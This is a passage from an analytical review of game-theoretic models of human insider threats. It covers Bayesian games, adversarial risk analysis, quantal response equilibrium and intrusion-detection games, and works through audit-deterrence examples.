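For example, suppose that the insider is certainly malicious, with *A* = 1, *c* = 0.75 and *g* = 0.5. If each of the defender's moves costs 0.24, the defender holds the resource 76% of the time, which is just enough to make stealing worthwhile for the insider. The defender then gets 1 − 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.26. If each move costs 0.6, the attacker moves more often and the defender holds the resource only 70% of the time. Stealing no longer covers the insider's costs, so the insider abstains and the defender gets 0.4.

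Jiao and colleagues explain this through general deterrence theory, but the insider in the example abstains because there is less to steal, not because anyone threatens them. The result depends on an outside attacker taking the insider's share first, so it does not imply that a firm should make its own defences more expensive.

The model's treatment of uncertainty is less convincing. The insider chooses one *γ* to suit an average of the malicious and corrupt payoffs, as if they did not know their own motives. In an ordinary Bayesian game, each type would choose separately, and the corrupt insider would always steal. The single *γ* also explains why the probability of an inadvertent insider has no effect on the equilibrium. In the audit example, by contrast, the number of harmless users determines whether auditing is worthwhile.

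The 2025 version also seems to contain a mistake. For a faster defender, the printed condition for the insider to abstain gives the bribe the opposite sign from the one the payoffs imply. With the numbers in the first simulation, the insider would abstain under that condition even though stealing would be profitable. The example above is unaffected because it has no corrupt insider.

Jiao and colleagues also tested the model on cloud servers, where the insider's type changed over 36 runs. The defender's total payoff was 8.70 with the Bayesian strategies and 5.28 with strategies designed for a known type, when only a quarter of the guesses about the type were right. The formulas give the defender the same rate, 0.5, in both cases, so the difference comes from the attacker, who moves at a rate of 0.1 in the Bayesian case and up to 0.4 in the other. A defender cannot choose the attacker's rate,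 so the test does not show that a defender would gain by switching to the Bayesian strategies. In the 2026 journal version of *BG-FlipIn*, Jiao, Chen and Hong report three applications instead of two.

The earlier paper *Defense for Advanced Persistent Threat with Inadvertent or Malicious Insider Threats* (Chen, Chen and Hong, 2022) models a three-player game in which the defender should defend more actively against inadvertent insiders than malicious ones, although malicious insiders cause the defender greater losses.

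### Estimating the insider's intention

A defender can try to infer an insider's intention from the insider's actions, instead of starting with probabilities over a few types. *Game-Theoretic Learning-Based Mitigation of Insider Threats* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats this hidden intention as a set of unknown numbers to estimate.

The paper's main example is a lane change. The driver behind pretends to make room, then speeds up to cause a light collision and claim on the insurance. This driver's costs depend on the gap between the cars, their speeds and the effort of accelerating. They also include a penalty for departing from what a cooperative driver would do, which represents the risk of getting caught. With costs of this form, the dishonest driver's best acceleration is a linear function of the gap and the speeds, and the coefficients of that function reveal the driver's intention.

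The driver in front knows that the function is linear but not what the coefficients are. At each moment, this driver's control system

1. predicts how the other car will move, using the current estimates;
2. compares the prediction with what happened;
3. adjusts the estimates to reduce the error;
4. steers in the best way for the new estimates.

Steady driving reveals little, so the system also adds small oscillations to its own acceleration and observes the response. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values exponentially fast if the motion is varied enough. In their simulation, the driver in front wanted a gap of 73 metres and the dishonest driver wanted none. A sideswipe occurred without the estimates, but with them the gap returned to 73 metres. Recovery was slower when the response started two or four seconds late.

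The defender needs no prior here but must know the form of the insider's strategy, which is a strong requirement outside engineering. The insider also plans as if the partner will cooperate, and does not adapt when the partner begins to resist. A dishonest clerk who noticed the equivalent of those oscillations, such as an oddly tempting file, would probably be more careful. Cars also supply a continuous stream of measurements, while a fraudster may do only a few revealing things in a year.

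### Users whose loyalty changes

The models so far assume that a user's type is fixed, but many insiders turn against an employer only after something goes wrong at work. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) lets users move between four loyalty types, which are loyal, negligent, disgruntled and malicious. Probing the system's limits makes a loyal user more likely to become disgruntled. Misuse of access can turn a disgruntled user malicious, and users rarely become loyal again.

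Each user also has two psychological characteristics that change over time. The first is *present bias*, the tendency to give less weight to everything after today. In the audit example, suppose punishment comes weeks after the attack and the insider gives the future half weight. The penalty of 6 then counts as 3, and the audit probability needed to deter the insider rises from 0.4 to 4/7, or about 0.57.

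The second is a *reference point*, the outcome that a user regards as breaking even. *Loss aversion* means that falling short of it hurts more than exceeding it by the same amount pleases. If losses count double, an insider with no grievance becomes easier to deter, and an audit probability of 0.25 is enough. An insider who feels cheated out of 4 already counts abstaining as a loss of 4, and a successful attack would bring them back to even, so deterring them takes an audit probability of 0.4. In the 2026 model, repeated restrictions raise the reference point, so an administrator who keeps restricting innocent people can create the grievances that lead to attacks.

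Every day, the game proceeds as follows for each user:

1. The user acts, and nobody else sees the action directly.
2. The action affects activity scores for logins, directory lookups, removable devices, files, email and web use.
3. The platform uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the user's loyalty and psychological state.
4. It combines the scores into a single threat score.
5. Each member of a committee of detectors and reviewers recommends doing nothing, monitoring, escalating or suspending access.
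6. The platform decides. It ignores low scores, and for middling scores it either monitors the user or takes the committee's median recommendation. For high scores it takes the strictest one.
7. The user's loyalty and psychological state may change in response to what the user and the platform did.

As long as corrupt committee members are in the minority, the median stays within the range of what the honest members recommended. Under the strictest-recommendation rule, one corrupt member can get a user with a high score suspended.

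The solution is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. Nash equilibrium has no mediator, so players who randomise must do so independently. The 2026 paper presents the mediated approach as a way to coordinate the committee without requiring any member to commit to a strategy. However, the mediator must still commit to its whole plan of recommendations in advance, and everyone must trust the platform to carry it out.

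The test used CERT r6.2, a dataset of synthetic activity logs, and simulated attackers. Each run had 4,000 users, five of them malicious, and a committee of 25. With three corrupt committee members, the system caught 28.3% of malicious users before they first took data out, its best result, and false alarms stayed below 1.6%. With nine corrupt members, it caught 17.5% in time.

These results use the lowest reported threshold, at which the platform acts once it estimates a 75% probability that a user is malicious. Even then, the average intervention came about half a day after the first theft. With a 90% threshold, very few interventions came before the data was stolen.

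The system also intervened 1.7 to 4.5 days earlier than a "rational" baseline, which is the same model without present bias. Present bias makes the simulated insiders escalate impulsively and so leave more evidence. Much of the gain may therefore come from insiders who are easier to catch. Only a test on real records could show whether allowing for present bias helps to catch a given person sooner.

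The paper's guarantee of early detection has a similar limitation. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a user is malicious, because evidence then adds up. Starting from a prior of five malicious users in 4,000, the platform needs about 7.8 units of evidence to reach a 75% probability that a user is malicious. If a malicious user produces at least one unit a day on average, the expected wait is at most 7.8 days plus an allowance for overshooting the threshold. A patient insider who steals slowly can push the daily evidence close to zero, which makes the guaranteed limit on the wait too long to be useful. The paper responds that documented insiders do not seem to behave this way, but patient insiders are the least likely to be documented.

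### When the players do not share a prior

Joshi and colleagues raise a more basic objection to Bayesian games, arguing that it is unrealistic to assume the players know each other's priors. A firm does not publish its estimate of how many employees are malicious, and a malicious employee has no particular reason to guess it correctly.

In the audit example, the administrator can lose nearly twice as much when malicious users are wrong about what the administrator believes. Suppose that half of the users are malicious and the administrator knows it. The administrator audits with probability 0.4 and expects each malicious user to attack with probability 0.4. But the malicious users think everyone puts the share of malicious users at a tenth, so they expect no audits and all attack. The administrator loses 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.9 per round instead of 1.

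*Adversarial risk analysis*, the defender-only method that Joshi and colleagues propose, needs no common prior and requires fewer estimates. With *n* players, a Bayesian game needs *n*(*n* − 1) probability distributions, one for each player's beliefs about each of the others, while adversarial risk analysis needs *n* − 1.

The defender chooses the defence *d* with the highest expected utility,

*ψ*(*d*) = Σ *p*(*a* | *d*) Σ *p*(*s* | *d*, *a*) *u*(*d*, *a*, *s*),

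where the first sum runs over the possible attacks *a* and the second over their outcomes *s*. The hard part is *p*(*a* | *d*), the chance of each attack given the defence. The defender can guess it, or estimate it by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing many random cases and counting the results:

1. Draw an imaginary insider at random, with payoffs and beliefs that the defender considers plausible.
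2. Find the attack that would be best for this insider against defence *d*.
3. Repeat many times. The share of imaginary insiders who choose attack *a* is the estimate of *p*(*a* | *d*).

Joshi and colleagues apply this to a *defend-attack-defend* game, which uses the order of moves they argue for. The firm sets up a defence that the insider can see, the insider attacks, and the firm responds. When it responds, the firm knows whether the attack succeeded but may not have identified the attacker. They solve the game backwards, starting with the firm's best response in each situation. A second version of the model adds workplace culture, because surveillance can make staff feel distrusted and less willing to report what they see.

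### A worked example, and what it leaves unchecked

In the numerical example, a company that handles data chooses between anomaly detection, staff training and random audits. The attack can be small, medium or large. Afterwards the company can make a major upgrade to its defences, a minor one or none. With the utilities given, the minor upgrade is always best. The table shows the company's expected utility for each attack, followed by two averages over attacks, one using guessed probabilities and the other using 1,000 simulated insiders.

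| Defence | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack | Average, guessed | Average, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | −13 | −0.25 | 11.5 | −9.9 | 8.8 |
| Training | −23.5 | −7.5 | 8 | −7.6 | −10.7 |
| Random audits | −62.5 | −53 | −43.5 | −56.8 | −48.2 |

Large attacks look better for the company because they are more likely to fail and expose the attacker. The example also leaves out the greater damage a large attack does when it succeeds.

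Training is the best defence under the guessed probabilities, but anomaly detection is best under the simulated ones. The guess was that 80% of attacks against anomaly detection would be small, but 84% of the simulated insiders chose a large attack. In a February 2019 draft, Joshi and colleagues analysed the same scenario with different inputs, and random audits were the best defence in the simulation. Each of the three defences has therefore been best under some set of plausible-looking numbers.

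Sensitivity to inputs is a problem for most models, but adversarial risk analysis has a further weakness. In an equilibrium, what each player expects the other to do must match what the other does. Adversarial risk analysis does not require the defender's beliefs about the insider to meet this condition.

Suppose, in the audit example, that a quarter of users are malicious. The administrator does not know what audit rate the malicious users expect, and treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A malicious user attacks when expecting a rate below 0.4, so the administrator estimates the chance of an attack as 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. By that estimate, the expected loss from skipping an audit is 0.5, so the administrator never audits. Once the malicious users notice, they all attack, and the administrator loses an average of 1.25 per round, compared with 1 in the Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

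The company example has the same problem. The simulated insiders expect, with a probability of 80 to 90%, that the company will not upgrade at all after a failed attack. They value the lack of an upgrade so highly that they gain more from failure than from success. Using average figures, a large attack that the company traces to the insider is worth about 82 to the insider if it fails and about −51 if it succeeds. This is why so many of them launch large attacks against anomaly detection, where such attacks nearly always fail.

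But the company always makes the minor upgrade. If the insiders expected that, then based on the average figures, they would choose a small attack against anomaly detection and a large one against training. The company's expected utility would be −13 with anomaly detection and 8 with training, so the recommendation would change.

A defender can make this check by hand by asking whether the imaginary insiders' expectations fit the resulting plan. This is much less demanding than assuming a common prior. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the method still lacks a systematic way to test how input errors affect the answer and has no general version for players with bounded rationality.

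## Quantal response equilibrium: players who make mistakes

In a Nash equilibrium, no player chooses an action that is even slightly worse than another. In the audit example, a perfectly rational insider would stop attacking altogether if the audit probability rose from 0.40 to 0.41, but few people react that sharply to such a small change.

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) replaces the sudden switch with a gradual one. Players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and each player allows for the other's errors. McKelvey and Palfrey defined QRE in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995) and proved that such an equilibrium always exists. It is a model of *bounded rationality*, meaning any systematic departure from always choosing the best action.

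### Noisy payoffs and the logit formula

Each player sees the expected payoff of every action with a random error added, and picks the action that looks best. The error can be a miscalculation, or something that matters to the player but that the model leaves out, such as an argument with a manager that morning. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that if these influences are private, a QRE is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which each player's type is their set of errors.

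Most applications assume a particular bell-like distribution of errors, which leads to the *logit* formula. The probability of choosing action *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(*λU*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*λU*(*b*)),

where *U*(*a*) is the expected payoff of *a* and the sum runs over all the actions *b* that the player could take. The *precision*, *λ*, measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. With two actions and *λ* = 1, a player chooses the better one 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 95% of the time if it is better by 3. Expensive mistakes are therefore rarer than cheap ones.

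In the audit example, attacking gains the insider 4 − 10*p* compared with abstaining, and auditing gains the administrator 5*q* − 1 compared with not auditing. The attack probability *q* and the audit probability *p* must satisfy

*q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*λ*(4 − 10*p*))),

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*λ*(5*q* − 1))).

Each probability depends on the other, so a QRE is a *fixed point*, a pair of values that satisfies both equations at once. For *λ* = 1 the solution is *q* ≈ 0.221 and *p* ≈ 0.526, and each of these values leads to the other. If the audit probability is 0.526, an insider loses 1.26 on average by attacking, and the formula gives an attack probability of 0.221. At that attack rate, auditing is better than not auditing by about 0.10, which gives an audit probability of 0.526.

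In the Nash equilibrium, the insider randomises because attacking and abstaining are equally good, whereas in the QRE the insider attacks about as often by mistake, even though attacking is clearly worse.

### Following the path from coin-tossing to Nash equilibrium

When *λ* is zero, both players ignore payoffs and choose each action with equal probability. As *λ* grows without limit, errors disappear and the QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium, as McKelvey and Palfrey proved.

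Shapley's method for zero-sum stochastic games may not find the values in between. It substitutes each answer back into the equation until the numbers settle, but here they may never settle. With *λ* = 1 and a starting attack probability of 0.5, the next three values are 0.015, 0.76 and 0.004, and the swings continue because each player keeps overreacting to the other's last move.

A more reliable method starts at *λ* = 0, where the answer is known, and follows the solution as *λ* rises. Gambit, a software package for game theory, does this in small steps. It uses the slope of the path to predict the next point, then corrects the prediction with Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations. If the correction converges quickly, Gambit makes the next step longer. It stops when neither player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching actions.

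The audit example has one Nash equilibrium and one QRE for each value of *λ*, but other games can have several of both. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, explain that one curve of QREs, called the *principal branch*, always starts from coin-tossing. In most games this curve leads to a single Nash equilibrium, so analysts can use it to choose among several. Any other curves join pairs of Nash equilibria.

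McKelvey and Palfrey extended the idea to games played in sequence in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). Their *agent QRE* applies the formula separately at each decision, as if a different person made each one, so the prediction can depend on how the modeller divides up a choice. Suppose an insider with *λ* = 0 chooses among abstaining, copying files and deleting files. The probability of an attack is two thirds if this is a single choice, but one half if the insider first decides whether to attack and then how.

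Sequential games also take a lot of computation to solve, because the number of complete plans grows exponentially with the number of decisions. In *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games via a Sequence-Form Variant*, Hou (2026) follows the path using sequences of actions instead of complete plans. The number of sequences grows only in proportion to the number of decision points.

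### Doubling the insider's penalty

In the audit example, QRE and Nash equilibrium differ most clearly on the effect of punishment. In the Nash equilibrium, doubling the insider's penalty from 6 to 12 reduces audits but not attacks. In the QRE with *λ* = 1, the same change cuts the attack probability from 0.221 to 0.105 and the audit probability from 0.526 to 0.384.

In a Nash equilibrium, the penalty does not affect the attack probability, because that probability has to keep the administrator indifferent between auditing and not auditing. An administrator who makes errors will mix the two actions without being indifferent, and audits less only when attacks become rarer. A harsher penalty therefore reduces attacks. The administrator then audits less, but not by enough for attacks to return to their earlier level.

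The size of the effect depends heavily on *λ*:

| Precision *λ* | Attack probability, penalty 6 | Attack probability, penalty 12 | Audit probability, penalty 6 | Audit probability, penalty 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.305 | 0.149 | 0.565 | 0.468 |
| 1 | 0.221 | 0.105 | 0.526 | 0.384 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.121 | 0.473 | 0.312 |
| 5 | 0.189 | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.271 |
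| 10 | 0.193 | 0.179 | 0.414 | 0.260 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.250 |

Doubling the penalty halves attacks when *λ* is 0.5 or 1, but reduces them by only 7% when *λ* is 10. It has no effect if players choose at random, because they ignore the penalty, or if they are perfectly rational, because they offset it completely.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved for a similar game that the direction of such an effect does not depend on the logit formula. Their argument also applies to the audit example. Suppose the penalty rose and attacks did not fall. Auditing would be at least as attractive as before, so the administrator would audit at least as often. But an insider facing a harsher penalty and no fewer audits would have less to gain from attacking and would attack less often, which contradicts the assumption. Goeree and colleagues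 report that laboratory experiments on games of this kind agree with the prediction.

A firm deciding whether to punish more harshly would reach opposite conclusions from the two models. Under Nash, a harsher penalty leaves the administrator's average loss at 1 per round, and unaudited attacks rise from 12 to 15 per 100 rounds because the administrator audits less. In the QRE with *λ* = 1, unaudited attacks fall from about 10.5 to 6.5 per 100 rounds, and the administrator's average loss falls from 1.05 to 0.71 per round.

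Halving the cost of an audit to 0.5 halves the attack probability under Nash, but in the QRE with *λ* = 1 it only lowers it from 0.221 to 0.156. Doubling the penalty prevents more attacks in this QRE. The administrator would still slightly prefer the cheaper audits, with a loss of 0.62 compared with 0.71 for the doubled penalty, because each audit costs less.

None of these figures includes the harm severe penalties can do, such as discouraging colleagues from reporting someone or hurting a person who was wrongly accused. QRE gives a reason to expect some deterrence from punishment, but it does not show that harsher punishment is worthwhile.

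### When only one player makes mistakes

In QRE, both players make mistakes. In models with *one-sided quantal response*, only the attacker does, while the defender calculates perfectly and allows for the attacker's errors. This may suit a security team that has software and months to plan, and faces people acting on impulse. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) uses the same structure outside security. One player chooses by quantal response after conversations with several others, who know the player chooses this way and commit in advance to how they will converse.

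One-sided models differ in whether the defender moves first. The table compares the possibilities in the audit example, with *λ* = 1 for any player who makes mistakes. Each cell shows the change when the penalty rises from 6 to 12.

| Who makes mistakes | Attack probability | Audit probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player (Nash) | 0.200 → 0.200 | 0.400 → 0.250 |
| Both players (QRE) | 0.221 → 0.105 | 0.526 → 0.384 |
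| Insider only, both choose at once | 0.200 → 0.200 | 0.539 → 0.337 |
| Insider only, administrator commits first | 0.051 → 0.022 | 0.69 → 0.49 |
| Administrator only, both choose at once | 0.119 → 0 | 0.400 → 0.269 |

When both players choose at the same time, the harsher penalty deters attacks only because the administrator makes mistakes. If only the insider errs, the administrator again mixes only when indifferent, so the attack probability returns to 0.2 whatever the penalty. If only the administrator errs, it still audits just often enough under the harsher penalty that a rational insider never attacks.

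How much punishment deters insiders in this game depends more on whether the firm reduces its audits when attacks become rarer than on how well insiders calculate. Many firms set an audit budget once a year and would be slow to cut it.

The result changes again under *commitment*, which means being bound to a strategy that the other player knows before choosing. The administrator now picks the *p* that minimises its expected loss, *p* + 5(1 − *p*)*q*, knowing how *q* depends on *p*. A perfectly rational insider would not attack at any audit probability above 0.4. But at 0.4, an insider with *λ* = 1 attacks half the time, and the administrator's expected loss is 1.9 per round. Auditing with probability 0.69 reduces the loss to 0.77, because the extra audits protect against insiders who attack when it isn't in their interest.

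A result from one of these models may therefore not hold in another. In particular, fitting quantal response to attackers alone cannot show that QRE describes the whole contest, because it does not test whether defenders err in the same way.

### Can QRE fit any behaviour?

QRE became popular largely because it fits laboratory data better than Nash equilibrium does. But a good fit may mean very little. Haile and colleagues proved that if the modeller can freely choose the distribution of errors, QRE can match any behaviour in any single game, as long as every action has some chance of occurring.

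Suppose, for example, that the insider attacks 90% of the time and the administrator audits 90% of the time. The theory can fit this behavior even though the insider loses 5 on average from each attack. Suppose the insider's error makes attacking look better by 6 nine times in ten, and worse by 54 the rest of the time. The average error is zero, as the theory requires, and attacking appears to gain 1 on 90% of occasions. For the administrator, auditing has an advantage of 3.5 at this attack rate. An error that makes auditing look worse by 4.5 one time in ten, and better by 0.5 otherwise, also averages zero and gives an audit probability of exactly 90%.

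In this example, the errors for different actions are independent but have different distributions. Haile and colleagues proved that the result also holds if the errors have the same distribution but may be correlated. Requiring errors to be both independent and identically distributed, as logit does, rules out many outcomes.

Goeree and colleagues replied by restricting the players' responses directly. In a *regular* QRE:

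- every action has some chance of occurring;
- small changes in payoffs cause small changes in behaviour;
- raising an action's expected payoff makes a player more likely to choose it;
- a player chooses a better action more often than a worse one.

These conditions exclude the 90% example, because the insider would choose the worse action more often. In the audit example, they allow only two regions and the point where they meet. In one region, the audit probability is above 0.5 and the attack probability is between 0.2 and 0.5. In the other, the audit probability is between 0.4 and 0.5 and the attack probability is below 0.2. Together, the regions cover 17% of all possible pairs of probabilities. Goeree and colleagues found nearly the same share, 16.7%, in their example.

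Logit with one *λ* for both players is much stricter than regular QRE, since it allows only the points on a single curve. With a separate *λ* for each player, logit can fit any point that regular QRE allows in a two-by-two game such as this. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* adds symmetry conditions that narrow the predictions of regular QRE without requiring the logit formula.

Haile and colleagues prefer tests that compare behaviour across games. If the cost of an audit changes but the insider's payoffs do not, it is reasonable to assume that the insider's errors keep the same distribution. The insider should then attack less often in the version with more audits. If attacks rose along with audits, the theory would not fit the data under any error distribution shared by both versions. Haile and colleagues also show that removing one of a player's options should never make the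 remaining options less likely if the other players' behaviour stays the same.

Failing one of these tests does not necessarily rule out quantal response. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016), which compares choices across several games, notes that a failure could also occur because players dislike risk, because their errors vary between games, or because different groups are playing different equilibria.

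The replies succeed, but they change what counts as evidence for QRE. A close fit to one game is weak support, especially when the researcher chose *λ* to produce that fit. The penalty prediction provides a better test because it compares two games and follows from any regular QRE, though it assumes that the insider responds to payoffs in the same way when the penalty changes.

### Precision depends on the scale of payoffs

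The formula multiplies *λ* by a payoff, so the value of *λ* depends on the payoff's units. If an analyst restates the audit example with every payoff ten times larger, keeping *λ* at 1 has the same effect as raising it to 10 in the original. The predicted attack probability falls from 0.221 to 0.193, although nothing about the workplace has changed. Bland and Turocy describe *λ* as measured in units of inverse utility, so a value estimated with payoffs in dollars means something different when payoffs are in thousands of dollars.

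Converting the units solves that problem, but it doesn't settle whether people choose more accurately when more money is at stake. In the logit model, they do. Goeree and colleagues cite experiments by Laury and Holt in which payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred, but choices remained just as variable. A *power-law* rule fitted those results better. It makes the probability of an action proportional to its payoff raised to some power, so multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the probabilities. In its basic form, the rule cannot handle negative payoffs, which any model of punishment is likely to need.

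A single *λ* often fails to carry over from one setting to another. Haile and colleagues list studies in which one value could not fit both players in an asymmetric game, or predicted poorly across different games. One reason, according to *Homogeneity Bias*, is that a fitted *λ* usually summarises people who differ in precision, and that summary can change with the payoffs.

Precision can also change within an experiment. Bland and Turocy reanalysed data from a two-by-two game studied by Ochs. The best-fitting *λ* was about 1.9 in the first 16 rounds, 1.6 in the next 16 and 3.3 in the 16 after that. In the last four rounds, Nash equilibrium fitted best, so *λ* was infinite, which implies that players made no mistakes. A common shortcut, which uses the observed frequencies instead of solving for the equilibrium, gave a *λ* of zero for those same four rounds, which implies that players chose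 at random.

This is a serious problem for precise forecasts about insiders. No firm sees enough attacks under known payoffs to estimate *λ* well, and a value estimated from students playing for small sums may not apply to someone risking a career.

The direction of the penalty effect is harder to reverse. Suppose that doubling the penalty also makes the insider more erratic, lowering the insider's precision *λ* from 1 to 0.5, while the administrator's stays at 1. The attack probability still falls, from 0.221 to 0.163. It would rise only if the insider's precision fell by more than about 70%.

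### Do players know how often others err?

QRE lets players make mistakes when they choose an action, but it assumes that each player knows the probability of each of the other's actions, errors included. If the errors represent private influences on the players, the usual justification also requires everyone to know how those influences are distributed. Joshi and colleagues complain that Bayesian games assume too much shared knowledge, and their complaint also applies to QRE.

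Players might instead learn these probabilities from experience. In *Stochastic game theory*, Holt (2026) recommends equilibrium models, whether Nash or quantal response, for behaviour that has settled after people have adjusted to each other. For games that people play once, Holt suggests models of introspection, in which players reason about what others will do. An administrator who monitors thousands of people for years may have time to adjust, but an employee considering a first theft has not had that practice, so QRE's assumption about beliefs is probably least accurate for the insider.

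Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, developed two versions of quantal response equilibrium in which players differ in precision, meaning how sensitive their choices are to payoffs. In one, everyone knows how precision varies among the players. In the other, everyone underestimates the precision of others.

An extreme case of such underestimation shows how much beliefs matter. Suppose both players in the audit example have *λ* = 1, but each thinks the other chooses by tossing a coin. The insider expects to lose 1 by attacking and does so with probability 0.269. The administrator expects an attack half the time and audits with probability 0.818. Doubling the penalty then cuts the attack probability to 0.018, a much larger fall than in QRE, because the insider does not expect the administrator to audit less. The administrator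 keeps auditing at the same rate because it does not expect the insider to respond to the penalty.

Experiments suggest that real errors in belief are less uniform. Friedman (2019) found that people in different roles misjudged their opponents in qualitatively different ways, even though everyone saw and played the same games. The proposed explanation is that players think harder about a game when their own payoffs are more lopsided. If the same holds at work, an insider and an administrator would misjudge each other in different ways, and a model that gave both the same bias would be wrong about at least one of them.

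## Quantal response in games between insiders and intrusion detectors

In many organisations, software does much of the monitoring. An *intrusion detection system* searches logs and network traffic for signs of misuse, and an *intrusion prevention system* can also block what it finds. *A game-based intrusion detection mechanism to confront internal attackers* (Kantzavelou and Katsikas, 2010) models such a system as the insider's opponent and uses quantal response equilibrium to predict the insider's moves.

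### Four moves and four responses

Katsikas (2010) describes the game in a set of lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection Systems*. The insider works normally, makes a mistake, prepares an attack or attacks, and the system has four responses, labelled C, R, W and S. Whatever the insider does, C gives the insider the best outcome and S the worst, so C presumably lets the insider continue and S stops them.

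Katsikas ranks the 16 possible outcomes for each player. The payoffs given for two outcomes match their positions in the rankings, where 1 is the worst and 16 the best. The table below fills in the other payoffs the same way, with tied outcomes sharing the lower position. Each cell lists the insider's payoff first.

| | C (continue) | R | W | S (stop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Works normally** | 15, 16 | 10, 6 | 8, 5 | 7, 3 |
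| **Makes a mistake** | 12, 4 | 6, 7 | 4, 8 | 2, 13 |
| **Prepares an attack** | 14, 2 | 4, 9 | 2, 10 | 1, 14 |
| **Attacks** | 16, 1 | 12, 11 | 10, 12 | 8, 15 |

Attacking is the insider's best move whatever the system does. The system's best response to an attack is to stop the user, so the only Nash equilibrium is for the insider to attack and the system to stop the attack, with payoffs of 8 and 15. Both players would do better if the insider worked normally and the system allowed it, with payoffs of 15 and 16. Katsikas argues that the players would therefore not stay at the Nash equilibrium forever.

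In the audit example, an audit turns a profitable attack into a loss. In this game, an insider who is stopped gets 8 for attacking and 7 for working normally. No response can deter an attack within a single round.

Two of the insider's moves, making a mistake and preparing an attack, don't fit the game well. People do not choose to make mistakes, and in this table a mistake always has a lower payoff than normal work. Preparing an attack always has a lower payoff than attacking, because the payoffs ignore what the preparation makes possible later. Lye and Wing's stochastic game avoids this second problem by moving to a more valuable state once the attacker has installed a password sniffer.

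### From rankings to numbers

*Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility* uses gambles to measure how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another, which a ranking alone does not show. Suppose the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. If an insider is indifferent between a certain outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the certain outcome has a utility of 0.7.

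Kantzavelou et al. (2022), in *A multiplayer game model to detect insiders in wireless sensor networks*, use this term for a simpler procedure that does not require asking anyone about gambles. They assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best, place the others in between according to rank, and multiply all the values by a common factor to remove the fractions.

The shortcut does not distort the Nash equilibrium of the 2010 game, which depends only on the rankings. QRE also depends on the size of the gap between two payoffs, which determines how often a player chooses the worse action. In the table, an attack that meets no resistance is only one point better than an ordinary day's work. The gap would presumably be much larger for a fraudster who could gain a year's salary.

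### What quantal response predicts

Applying the logit formula to the table, with the same precision *λ* for both players, gives these probabilities:

| Precision *λ* | Insider attacks | Insider works normally | System stops the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1 | 0 | 1 |

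Katsikas reports that QRE confirms the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. This agreement is not independent support, because QRE always approaches a Nash equilibrium as *λ* grows, and this game has only one.

The table also shows that *λ* cannot explain why most insiders work honestly. Katsikas describes insiders as normally acting in line with their duties, but with these payoffs normal work never makes up more than about a third of moves. Attacks are more common than normal work at every positive *λ*. This follows from the payoff rankings alone, because any regular QRE gives the better action a higher probability. A model in which most insiders work honestly needs something else, such as honest types or consequences that last beyond the round.

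The effect of *λ* also depends on the units of the payoffs. If the payoffs ran from 0 to 1 instead of from 1 to 16, a *λ* of 1 would give an attack probability of 0.31 instead of 0.77.

QRE is more useful in a longer version of the game, in which the insider moves, the system responds and the insider moves again. This version has four Nash equilibria. To choose among them, Katsikas calculates QREs starting from equal probabilities for every strategy, much as Gambit does when it follows the principal branch.

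The result is that if the insider starts with an attack and the system responds with anything other than S, the insider is then equally likely to work normally, prepare another attack or attack again. Katsikas concludes that the system may get a second chance. This is a weak forecast because it rules out only a mistake by the insider.

Katsikas also lists as a finding that the players "do not play utterly rationally", but QRE assumes this from the start, and the slides report no observations of insiders from which to estimate *λ*. Researchers in this field often use models in place of records. *Detection and prediction of insider threats to cyber security*, a review of 37 articles published up to 2015, found that game theory was a popular source of insider threat data.

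### Play that continues after detection

Kantzavelou and Katsikas also repeat the game indefinitely, which gives the insider a reason to work normally. Suppose the system lets the user continue until it detects an attack, then blocks everything the user does from then on. The insider gains 1 point from an attack but, if detected, loses 7 points in every later round. If the system detects every attack, the insider does better by working normally for any discount factor above 1/8. With a discount factor of 0.8, the system needs to detect only about 4% of attacks. However, a single false alarm would permanently lock out an honest user.

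Joshi and colleagues consider this model more realistic than the earlier one by Liu and colleagues, but they object that the attacker remains in the game and play continues after the system detects and stops an attack.

This assumption makes a large difference. Suppose the system stops every user in every round, and an insider caught attacking also loses the job and gets 0 from then on. The insider now gets 8 once by attacking, or 7 in every round by working normally. With a discount factor above 1/8, working normally is better for the insider, so attacking in every round is no longer an equilibrium.

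Play should continue in some cases. For example, Katsikas counts *masqueraders*, who use someone else's account, as insiders, and a defender may stop a masquerader without learning who it was.

Joshi and colleagues also object that the insider moves first, as if the firm had no defences in place. Suppose instead that the firm has a known policy of letting normal work continue and stopping attacks, and that the system can tell the two apart. The insider then gets 15 for working normally and 8 for attacking, and so has no reason to attack.

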